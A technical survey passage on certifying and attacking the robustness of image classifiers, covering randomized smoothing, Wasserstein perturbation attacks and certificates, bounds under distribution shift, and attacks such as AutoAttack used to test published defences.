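To classify an image $x$ with a trained network $f$, make many copies of $x$, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and run $f$ on each copy. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\xi)=c\big], \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Suppose class $a$ wins with probability $p_a$ and no other class has a probability above $p_b$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same answer after any change with Euclidean length below

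$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. If we know only that the other classes share the remaining probability, then $p_b=1-p_a$ and the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_a)$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_a=0.9$, the radius is 0.64.

The proof for two classes looks for the network that would lose the most votes. A change $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all networks that give class $a$ a share of $p_a$ at $x$, the one that loses most has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ (this follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics). Its share for class $a$ falls to

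$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_a)$. In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves class $a$ with at least 61% of the votes. Since $f$ could be this worst network, no larger radius follows from the vote shares alone.

Equivalently, $\Phi^{-1}(p_a)$, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any network.

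The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has a typical length of about 97, while the certified radii are below 1. Training only on clean photographs does not expose a network to noise this large, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

### The number of copies and the confidence level

Nobody can compute $p_a$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on an estimate:

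1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_a$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, report the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise abstain.

For each image, the procedure therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that is too large, so we should expect no more than ten false certificates among 10,000 test images. Cohen and colleagues found that changing the confidence level had little effect on certified accuracy.

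The number of copies matters more, because it caps the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the best lower bound with failure probability $\alpha$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. At 99.9% confidence this gives:

| Copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\,\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $2.46\,\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\,\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | $3.81\,\sigma$ |

A thousand times more work brings a radius about two and a half times as large. The practical way to certify larger radii is to add more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues got these results on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50:

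| Radius | Best $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds. Predicting a class without certifying a radius needs far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can make the classifier abstain with a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie.

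### Searching for harmful movements of light

Gaussian noise protects against changes of small Euclidean length, but gives little protection against changes that are small only in pixel-mass distance, such as a pen stroke that shifts by one pixel. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) uses PGD to search for harmful changes of the second kind.

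They scale each image so that its brightness adds up to 1. After each gradient step, the search has to replace the new image $w$ with the nearest image $z$ whose transport distance from the original $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{z,\,\Pi}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pi\mathbf 1=x,\;\; \Pi^\top\mathbf 1=z,\;\; \sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\varepsilon$$

The plan $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount of light that goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, the plan has 614,656 entries, too many for an exact solution at every step. Wong and colleagues therefore add an entropy term, $\kappa\sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$, which forces the best plan into the form

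$$\Pi_{ij} = e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\mu C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j}$$

This leaves only two numbers per pixel, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$, plus a single penalty $\mu$ on distance. The projected Sinkhorn method updates them in a repeating cycle. It sets $\alpha$ so that the light leaving each pixel equals the light that was there, sets $\beta$ so that the arriving light matches the new image, $z=w-\kappa\beta$, and then adjusts $\mu$ to bring the total transport distance towards its limit. To save more time, the method only lets light move within a window of 5 by 5 pixels.

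At a budget of 0.1, enough to move 10% of the light by one pixel, the attack reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. With adversarial training against the same attack, accuracy was 76%.

This defence was much weaker than it looked. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the projection returns images much closer to the original than the budget requires. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020), Hu, Salman and colleagues found that the attack often used less than half its budget. Their new attack took larger steps and followed the gradient itself instead of only its sign. At one budget, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 82% accuracy under the old attack and 20% under the new one. They also made the corresponding MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test digits by dividing the brightness by 30, which leaves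 the pixel-mass distance at zero.

A certificate would prove that a network is robust, but Wong and colleagues pointed out why the usual verification methods fail for Wasserstein perturbations. These methods first work out the range of values that each pixel can take. A small transport budget can empty almost any single pixel into its neighbours, or fill it from them, so each range covers nearly every possible pixel value, and the ranges together allow almost any image.

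### Noise on the flows between pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, gave the first certificate for this kind of change. They describe a change to an image by its flows, where each flow is the net amount of light that crosses the border between two neighbouring pixels. For example, if a row of three pixels has light $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ and 0.1 moves from the first pixel to the third, the flow is 0.1 across each of the two borders, or 0.2 in total. This equals the transport cost, since 0.1 of the light has moved two pixels.

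The same is true of whole images if we measure distance in horizontal and vertical steps. Every long move can be split into steps between neighbouring pixels, so the $W_1$ distance between two images is the smallest total flow $\|\delta\|_1$ that turns one into the other. The transport ball around an image therefore becomes an ordinary $\ell_1$ ball around zero in the space of flows.

Wasserstein smoothing adds its noise there. For every border, it draws a random number from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and moves that much light across. Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability that the network then chooses class $i$. The theorem is that if

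$$p_i(x)\ \ge\ e^{2\sqrt2\,\rho/\sigma}\,\max_{j\ne i}p_j(x)$$

then no rival overtakes class $i$ on any image within $W_1$ distance $\rho$ of $x$.

To see why, take an altered image that differs from $x$ by a flow $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_1\le\rho$. Adding noise to this image is the same as shifting the noise by $\delta$ and adding it to $x$. The Laplace density is proportional to $e^{-\sqrt2|t|/\sigma}$, so the shift changes the density of any noise pattern by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}$. At worst, the shift divides the leader's probability by this factor and multiplies a rival's by it. It is therefore enough for the leader's probability to be $e^{2\sqrt2\rho/\sigma}$ times that of any rival.

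In the experiments, Levine and Feizi measure distance between pixels in a straight line, which costs a factor of $\sqrt2$. If $p$ is the lower bound on the leader's probability, the certified radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The experiments used 10,000 noisy copies of each test image and 95% confidence. The median certified radius in the table is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct class.

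| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0% | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83.4% | 0.000179 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 68.8% | 0.000209 |

These guarantees are very small. The best MNIST radius allows 1.3% of the light to move by one pixel, and the best CIFAR-10 radius allows about 0.02%. At the lowest noise level on each dataset, the number of copies limited the radius. Ten thousand unanimous votes give radii of exactly 0.0101 and 0.000101, so more copies would have raised both medians.

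A simpler method, which adds Laplace noise to each pixel separately, also gives a certificate because moving light a distance of $\rho$ in total changes the pixel values by at most $2\rho$ in total. But its best median radius on MNIST was only 0.0062. Levine and Feizi suggest that noise on the flows does less damage because moving light within a region doesn't change the region's total brightness. For a square of 10 by 10 pixels, the variance of the total brightness is $100\sigma^2$ with pixel noise and $40\sigma^2$ with flow noise.

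On MNIST, the projected Sinkhorn attack needed a median budget about a hundred times the certified radius to fool the smoothed classifier. Since the attack later proved weak, the true gap is probably smaller. Results outside images are no better so far. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the method to time series and reported limited success in both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

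### Using flows without noise

Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, kept the flows and dropped the noise. Fix a reference image $R$ and describe every other image by a flow $\delta$ that produces it from $R$. The image is then $R+A\delta$ for a fixed matrix $A$, and the network's first layer can absorb this step:

$$W_1(R+A\delta)+b_1 = (W_1A)\,\delta+(W_1R+b_1)$$

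Here $W_1$ is the first weight matrix, not a distance. The result is an ordinary network that takes flows as input. Any existing method that can verify this network against changes $\delta$ with bounded $\|\delta\|_1$ also certifies the original network against movements of light.

Some flows in this ball would leave a pixel with negative light, so the verifier certifies against images that cannot exist. Adding the constraint $R+A\delta\ge0$ removes these flows. In an example with a linear classifier, this made the certified radius about 1.6 times as large. With a complete verifier, the radius is exact. With an incomplete verifier, the radius also depends on the choice of $R$, but every choice gives a valid proof, so one can try several and keep the largest radius for each image.

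On a three-layer MNIST network, the certified radii were about four times those of Wasserstein smoothing with a base network of similar accuracy. Wegel and colleagues don't claim that their method is better in general, because the verifier they used scales very badly with depth, whereas the smoothing certificate doesn't depend on depth.

### Accuracy when the whole dataset shifts

Smoothing can also certify average accuracy over a Wasserstein ball around a dataset. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues proved such a bound in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022), which appeared at a 2023 conference as *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*. Their classifier adds noise once, runs the network once and returns the answer, without taking a vote. Let $\bar h(x,y)$ be the probability that this answer is the correct label $y$.

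Two inputs at a distance $d$ have overlapping clouds of noisy copies. The total variation distance between the clouds is the most by which the probability of any event can differ between them. For Gaussian noise it is

$$\psi(d) = 2\Phi\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big)-1$$

A correct answer is one such event, so $\bar h$ differs by at most $\psi(d)$ between the two inputs. Since $\psi$ is concave, Jensen's inequality extends this to whole distributions, as it did for the concave certificate. With fixed labels and $W_1(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$,

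$$\big|\mathbb E_P[\bar h]-\mathbb E_Q[\bar h]\big| \le \psi(\varepsilon)$$

For example, if the randomised classifier is 70% accurate with $\sigma=0.5$, its accuracy stays above 62% on every distribution within $\varepsilon=0.1$. For any network, the slope of $\psi$ is at most about $0.4/\sigma$, which is 0.8 here. The bound holds for $p=1$ and therefore for every other order.

Only the accuracy on the original data still has to be estimated. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 noisy samples, and the whole certificate took about 25 seconds. The vote needs that many noisy copies for a single image. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so the samples must have repeated images, and the 99.9% confidence strictly applies to the test set, not to all photographs of that kind.

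### Colour, hue and brightness

Kumar and colleagues also add noise to the settings of an image transformation instead of the pixel values. They measure the distance between two images by the smallest change of settings that turns one into the other. If no change of settings does this, the distance is infinite. The proof requires that applying the transformation with settings $\theta_1$ and then $\theta_2$ has the same effect as applying it once with $\theta_1+\theta_2$.

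Colour shifts have this property if we multiply the red, green and blue values by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$ and then rescale the image so that its largest value is 1. With Gaussian noise of $\sigma=10$ added to the three exponents, one of the levels used in the experiments, doubling the red in every picture can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. For brightness and saturation, drawing two settings uniformly between 0 and $a$ gives $\psi(\varepsilon)=\min(\varepsilon/a,1)$.

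Hue is an angle, so the noise can rotate it by a uniformly random angle around the full circle. The noisy copies then have the same distribution whatever the original hue was, so $\psi$ is zero. Kumar and colleagues certified 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for hue shifts of any size. Keeping one randomly chosen colour channel and blanking the others similarly gave 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. These guarantees hold because the noise destroys the information that the shift would alter, so they suit tasks where colour hardly matters.

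The certified accuracy was often higher than the accuracy of an undefended network, even though that network was tested on random shifts rather than the worst ones. For changes in pixel values, Kumar and colleagues attacked an undefended network and skipped the images that would have needed the largest changes. Its accuracy was again well below the certified accuracy of the smoothed classifier. The certificate is therefore not vacuous, though an undefended network is a weak baseline.

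The bound also works in reverse, from altered data to the original. Some people poison their photographs with small changes so that a network trained on them will fail on clean ones. If the changes are small enough, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on poisoned validation images guarantees a minimum accuracy on clean images. This defence worked in the experiments, but the noise substantially lowered overall accuracy.

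### Compared with certificates built into training

Smoothing uses only the network's predictions, so it works on a black box and on architectures such as transformers, which are hard to build with a Lipschitz bound. In practice, the network must still classify noisy images accurately, which usually requires training it on them.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still fail after a tiny change, so anyone relying on the certificate has to add noise to the input for every prediction. The classifier of Kumar and colleagues uses a single noisy copy, which avoids running the network repeatedly, but it can give different answers to the same image. If the network classifies 60% of an image's noisy copies correctly, that image adds only 0.6 on average to the number of correct predictions, while a majority vote would usually add 1.

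Gaussian smoothing also gives weak guarantees for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 only guarantees that the prediction stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3/255, well below the usual budget of 8/255.

Smoothing still performs well at larger Euclidean radii. At radius 1 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 37% in 2019, far above the 22.4% of LipNeXt, a two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network from 2026. The smoothing figure comes from only 500 images, but sampling error cannot explain so large a gap. However, LipNeXt needs only one run to compute a prediction and its radius, while smoothing needs about 100,000 runs for each radius.

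## Certifying accuracy and testing it by attack

Most people who use a classifier want to know how many of its answers will stay correct, but several of the certificates so far bound the average loss. With cross-entropy, a classifier that answers wrongly has given the true label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the average loss is at most $B$ on every distribution in the ball, the error rate is at most $B/0.69$. A certified loss of 0.2 guarantees an error rate of at most 29%, but the bound gives no guarantee about accuracy when the certified loss is above 0.69.

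### Why a lower loss can mean more errors

A two-class network that gives every input the scores $(t,0)$, with $t>0$, classifies every image of the first class correctly, and an adversary who cannot change labels cannot make it misclassify them. Its cross-entropy on those images is $\log(1+e^{-t})$, which is 0.64 for $t=0.1$ and 0.007 for $t=5$. The networks with these two values of $t$ both have perfect robust accuracy on these images, but their worst-case losses differ by a factor of nearly a hundred.

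Because of this spread, a network with a lower average loss can make more errors. Suppose a network is confidently right ($t=5$) on 90% of the images and narrowly wrong ($t=-0.1$) on the other 10%. Its average loss is 0.08. A network that is narrowly right on every image makes no errors but has a loss of 0.64.

In a 2026 revision of the paper with the Jacobian bound, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that only one kind of loss avoids such reversals. If worst-case loss and worst-case error are to put any two models in the same order, for every sample and every budget, the loss must have the form

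$$\ell = b_y + a\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{wrong answer}], \qquad a>0$$

The constant $b_y$ can depend on the label. Fixed labels fix the class proportions, so $b_y$ adds the same amount to every model's loss. The proof for positive budgets places the data points far apart and keeps the scores constant around each one. The adversary can then change almost nothing, and the argument reduces to reversals like the one above. Cross-entropy doesn't have the required form, because it keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident.

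Another theorem in the paper shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose the dataset is one image of the first class at position 0, with $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Model A has $t=5$ everywhere except at a single point $1/9$ away, where $t=-0.01$. Model B has $t=0.01$ everywhere. The adversary can move 90% of the probability to A's weak point, since $0.9\times\tfrac19=0.1$.

| Model | Worst-case error | Worst-case cross-entropy |
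|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.63 |
| B | 0% | 0.69 |

Moving the weak point closer and shrinking the margins brings A's error as near to 100% as we like, while A still has the lower loss. The same can happen at every order $p$ and every positive budget if the loss function meets two conditions. The best correct answers must have a lower loss than any wrong answer, and the lowest-loss wrong answer must have a loss no higher than that of the worst correct answers. The hinge loss meets both conditions, and cross-entropy meets them easily. With ten classes, a correct answer can have a cross-entropy loss of almost 2.30, when all the probabilities are nearly equal, and a wrong one can have a loss of 0.69.

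The theorem allows any scoring function, even one with an isolated weak point, so it doesn't show how often trained networks disagree in this way. Le and colleagues looked for examples on CIFAR-10 by comparing a robust ResNet-18 with eight other networks. On the full test set, one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at every order they plotted. For each of the eight pairs, they also found an unaltered test image that only the network with the lower cross-entropy misclassified. They chose these images because they show a reversal, and their worst-case figures come from attacks. The experiment is good evidence that reversals happen with real networks, but it doesn't estimate how common they are.

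### The exact worst-case error

We can avoid the problem by certifying the error rate directly. Let $r_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the nearest input that the network assigns a label other than the true label of $x_i$. If the network already misclassifies $x_i$, then $r_i=0$.

Any probability that leaves $x_i$ and ends at an error has to travel at least $r_i$. If $v_i$ is the amount that does so, the budget requires $\sum_i v_i r_i^p\le\varepsilon^p$. Conversely, the adversary can send any amounts that satisfy this inequality to the nearest errors and leave everything else in place. For $n$ equally weighted inputs and finite $p$, the worst-case error is therefore exactly

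$$\max_v\Big\{\sum_i v_i \;:\; 0\le v_i\le \tfrac1n,\;\; \sum_i v_i r_i^p\le\varepsilon^p\Big\}$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which we fill a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. The best strategy is to take the inputs in order of increasing $r_i$ until the budget runs out. Any other plan uses some of the budget on a distant input while a closer one remains, and moving that budget to the closer input produces more errors. Only the last input may have to be split. The example with four inputs in the first section used this rule without proof.

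Ho-Nguyen and Wright, in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, derive the same result from the dual formula. They limit the average transport cost, so to apply their result to $W_p$ we use $r_i^p$ as the cost and $\varepsilon^p$ as the budget. With $p=1$, they also show that the worst-case error is at most $\rho$ exactly when

$$\rho\times(\text{average } r_i \text{ over the nearest share } \rho \text{ of the data}) \;\ge\; \varepsilon$$

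The average in brackets is known in finance as the conditional value-at-risk. It does not depend on how far the safest inputs are from an error, so extreme robustness on a few inputs cannot make up for fragility on many others.

For small budgets, the distributional criterion also separates models that score the same on a pointwise test. Suppose two classifiers make no errors on four inputs, and their nearest errors are at distances 0.2 and 0.4. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ a pointwise adversary can fool neither. Under $W_1$ the worst-case errors are $0.01/0.2=5\%$ and $0.01/0.4=2.5\%$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, when the budget is small enough, minimising the worst-case error selects the classifier with the largest such distance among those that make the fewest errors on the original data.

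### Putting certified radii and attacks into the formula

Nobody can compute the distances $r_i$ exactly for a large network, but we can bound them on both sides. A certified radius, from a Lipschitz constraint or randomised smoothing, is at most $r_i$. An attack that finds an error at distance $a_i$ shows that $r_i\le a_i$. Shorter distances make it easier for the adversary to cause errors, so solving the knapsack problem with certified radii gives an upper bound on the worst-case error, and solving it with the attack distances gives a lower bound.

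Take four equally weighted inputs with certified radii 0 (already wrong), 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$:

- A pointwise adversary cannot reach the input at 0.2, so the error is at most 25%.
- Under $W_2$ the budget is $0.1^2=0.01$. Moving all of the input at 0.2 uses $0.25\times0.04=0.01$, which is the whole budget. The error is at most 50%.
- Under $W_1$ the budget is 0.1. The input at 0.2 uses $0.25\times0.2=0.05$, and the remaining 0.05 moves $0.05/0.5=10\%$ of the total weight from the input at 0.5. The error is at most 60%.

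Suppose an attack on the same network finds errors at distances 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. The same calculation gives the lower bounds in the table.

| Adversary | Error found by attack | Certified limit on error |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 25% | 25% |
| $W_2$ | 36% | 50% |
| $W_1$ | 53% | 60% |

Published certified accuracies are enough to compute a rough version of this certificate. The BRONet network trained with generated images classifies 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with certified $\ell_2$ radii of at least 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. If we round every radius down to the nearest of these values, or to zero, we can guarantee at least 57.6% accuracy under $W_2$ and 43.1% under $W_1$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$, compared with 78.3% against a pointwise adversary. Above $\varepsilon=0.33$, the rounded radii give no guarantee under $W_2$. The full list of radii would give a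 better bound, so it would help if papers published it.

Each radius from smoothing has its own small chance of being too large, so to make all the radii valid at once with 99.9% confidence, we can divide the allowed failure probability by the number of images. For 10,000 images and 100,000 noisy copies of each, this lowers the largest possible radius only from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.60\sigma$. Images on which the classifier abstains get a radius of zero.

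### AutoAttack and the single image

The comparison with an attack is only useful if the attack is strong. Croce and Hein identified two common reasons why PGD makes networks look more robust than they are. Its step size is fixed, so it often stalls below the highest loss it could reach, and the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes when the network is very confident. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 changes no prediction, but the computed gradient then rounds to zero for most images. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, PGD was ineffective for this reason until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

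They replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, the loss is $-2/4=-0.5$, and it stays at $-0.5$ if we multiply all three logits by 1,000. The loss is positive only when the predicted class is wrong.

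Their improved search, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far. AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that aims at each of nine rival classes in turn.
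- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error.
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They recommend it as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench also allows for stronger attacks. Its leaderboard, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes, gives the accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the best known figure from any attack.

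### An attack on the whole dataset

AutoAttack gives every image the same budget, so it does not use the freedom that a finite $p$ allows. Until 2023, even papers that trained against a distributional adversary tested their networks with pointwise attacks. Bai and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, built an attack for the distributional case from the first-order formula for small budgets. For $p=2$ and Euclidean distance, each step is

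$$x \leftarrow \Pi\Big(x+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x\ell}{\Upsilon}\Big)$$

Here $\Upsilon$ is again the root-mean-square length of the gradients, so images with steeper gradients move further. The projection $\Pi$ rescales all the movements by a common factor so that their root-mean-square length equals $\varepsilon$, then clips the pixel values to their allowed range. For $p=\infty$, the movements no longer depend on the length of the gradients, and the method becomes ordinary PGD.

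The choice of loss made a large difference. Moving an image further once it is misclassified wastes budget, but cross-entropy and DLR both increase when the attack does this. The rectified DLR loss equals DLR while the image is classified correctly and is zero once it is misclassified. The table shows the average accuracy of leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, with budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$.

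| Ground cost | Pointwise AutoAttack | $W_2$, cross-entropy | $W_2$, DLR | $W_2$, rectified DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| $\ell_2$ | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

At the same $\varepsilon$, the true accuracy under $W_2$ can't exceed the pointwise figure, so the 61.32% and 79.00% for $\ell_\infty$ come from weak attacks. Only the rectified loss produces the expected drop in accuracy for both ground costs.

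Robustness to pointwise attacks also predicted the ranking under the $W_2$ attack poorly. One network trained on extra photographs kept 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack and 47.97% under the $W_2$ attack, while another kept 60.27% and 53.29%, respectively. A stronger $W_2$ attack could change the order again.

In one experiment, Bai and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly, and it made the network misclassify every one. They then gave their own attack a $W_2$ budget equal to the root-mean-square size of the Carlini-Wagner changes. That budget is enough to make all 1,000 wrong, since those changes fit within it, but their attack fooled the network on only 934. Their attack took about 50 minutes on a newer graphics processor, compared with four and a half hours for Carlini-Wagner.

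### Estimating accuracy from loss

Bai and colleagues also proposed a quick estimate of robust accuracy that needs no full attack. Let $C$ be the average loss on the inputs that the network gets right, $W$ the average on those it gets wrong, and $V(\varepsilon)$ the worst-case loss at budget $\varepsilon$. Their bound, rearranged, is

$$\text{loss of accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{V(\varepsilon)-V(0)}{W-C} + o(\varepsilon)$$

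Each input that changes from right to wrong raises the total loss by about $W-C$. If $C=0.2$, $W=2.2$ and the adversary can raise the average loss by 0.2, accuracy should fall by at most 10 percentage points. The calculation is fast because it estimates $V(\varepsilon)$ with the first-order formula. For 100 images and a ResNet-18, it takes about half a second, while AutoAttack takes 175 seconds.

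The bound assumes that the network keeps some accuracy and makes some errors on every distribution in the ball. It also assumes that the correctly classified inputs, taken as a group, shift by an amount that shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$, and that the misclassified inputs do too. Read literally, this second assumption fails for any network with continuous scores, because the adversary can move every correctly classified image by a small multiple of $\varepsilon$ without changing any answer, and the group then shifts in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

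The assumption excludes the knapsack attack, which stops perturbing each image as soon as it is misclassified. Pushing an image just over the boundary might raise its loss from 0.6 to 0.7, a twentieth of the rise of 2 used in the formula for the example. This is the same mismatch between loss and error as before, so the result is better described as an estimate than a certificate.

For pointwise budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, the estimate agreed well with measured accuracy on the RobustBench networks. At 8/255, the supposed lower bound was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks, so it was false for them. Bai and colleagues explain that the first-order formula underestimates the worst-case loss at this budget. As a rule of thumb, they suggest recomputing the estimate with a five-step attack and trusting the quick version only if the two estimates are close. This check is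 sensible, but the five-step attack also finds only a lower bound on $V(\varepsilon)$, so agreement doesn't prove that either estimate is valid.

### Finding nearby errors, then spending the budget

The attack by Le and colleagues follows the structure of the knapsack problem. It first searches for an error close to each image, then selects which images to move.

1. For each correctly classified image, choose the rival classes with the highest logits (three on CIFAR-10).
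2. For each rival, take up to 16 steps of length $\varepsilon/4$ in the direction that most increases the rival's logit relative to the correct one.
3. When the answer becomes wrong, repeatedly halve the segment between the last correct point and the first wrong one. After eight halvings, keep the wrong end.
4. Keep the closest error found for any rival, at a distance of up to $4\varepsilon$.
5. Decide by linear programming how much of each image's weight to move to its candidate points, subject to the total budget.

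With candidate points $z$ for image $i$, the linear program is

$$\max_{w\ge0}\;\sum_{i,z}w_{i,z}\,\ell(z) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_z w_{i,z}=\tfrac1n,\;\;\; \sum_{i,z}w_{i,z}\,d(x_i,z)^p\le\varepsilon^p$$

The original image is always among the candidates, so the adversary can leave it unchanged. When $\ell$ counts errors, the solution is the same as the greedy one, and at most one image has to be split. The program can also use candidates from any other attack and maximise another loss, such as cross-entropy.

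The main example is the ResNet-18 from the CIFAR-10 comparison, with 84.59% accuracy on unaltered images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. At $p=2$, the direct version of the 2023 attack reduced accuracy to 46.71%, and the two-stage attack reduced it to 25.19%. The next table shows accuracy when the same linear program uses candidates from different searches. The table's minimum-margin attack is a faster alternative to AutoAttack.

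| Source of the candidates | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New search | 12.89% | 25.19% | 58.54% | 4 |
| Minimum-margin attack | 17.31% | 32.74% | 56.01% | 2 |
| 2023 distributional attack | 18.39% | 31.42% | 62.28% | 5 |
| AutoAttack | 18.93% | 34.96% | 55.54% | 104 |

Most of the improvement at $p=2$ comes from changes other than the new search. Using the 2023 attack as a source of candidates already lowers accuracy from 46.71% to 31.42%. This version also ran the old attack at four times the budget and moved its errors back to the boundary by repeated halving, so the drop isn't due to the linear program alone. The halving step lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points at $p=1$ and $p=2$ across the datasets and four other attacks for which Le and colleagues tested it. Overshooting the boundary wastes budget, which matters much more when images share a budget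 than when each has its own.

For a pointwise adversary, the distance to an error doesn't matter as long as it is below $\varepsilon$, and in this setting AutoAttack is still the strongest attack in the table. The strongest attack at one order is evidently not guaranteed to be the strongest at another.

At $p=2$, the new search gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, on all 18 networks tested, and average accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower than with the best of the four other sources. The comparison includes AutoAttack on only three networks because of its running time. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison kept 73.82% accuracy under the strongest pointwise attack tested on it, 58.72% under the direct 2023 attack, and 42.57% under the two-stage $W_2$ attack. The average of 45.46% from the 2023 paper was therefore probably much too optimistic.

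Unlike AutoAttack and the 2023 attack, the new search algorithm, as printed, does not keep pixel values within their allowed range. Some of the errors it finds could therefore be on inputs that are not possible images. This would not matter for comparison with a certificate that covers the whole input space, but it could exaggerate the search's strength on real images and its advantage over the other two attacks.

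### Reading the gap between certificate and attack

With the knapsack we can put both kinds of evidence on the same scale:

1. Fix one classifier, one test set, the norm, the pixel scale, $p$ and $\varepsilon$. For smoothing, the attack must target the smoothed classifier and not the network inside it.
2. For each image, record the certified radius and the distance of the closest error found. Enter zero for both if the answer is already wrong.
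3. Check that no error lies inside a certified radius. A single violation means a mistake in the proof, the code or the arithmetic, except with smoothing, where a few can occur by chance.
4. Solve the knapsack once with the radii and once with the attack distances. The worst-case error on this test set lies between the two results.
5. If the interval is too wide, improve the evidence for the images that affect it.

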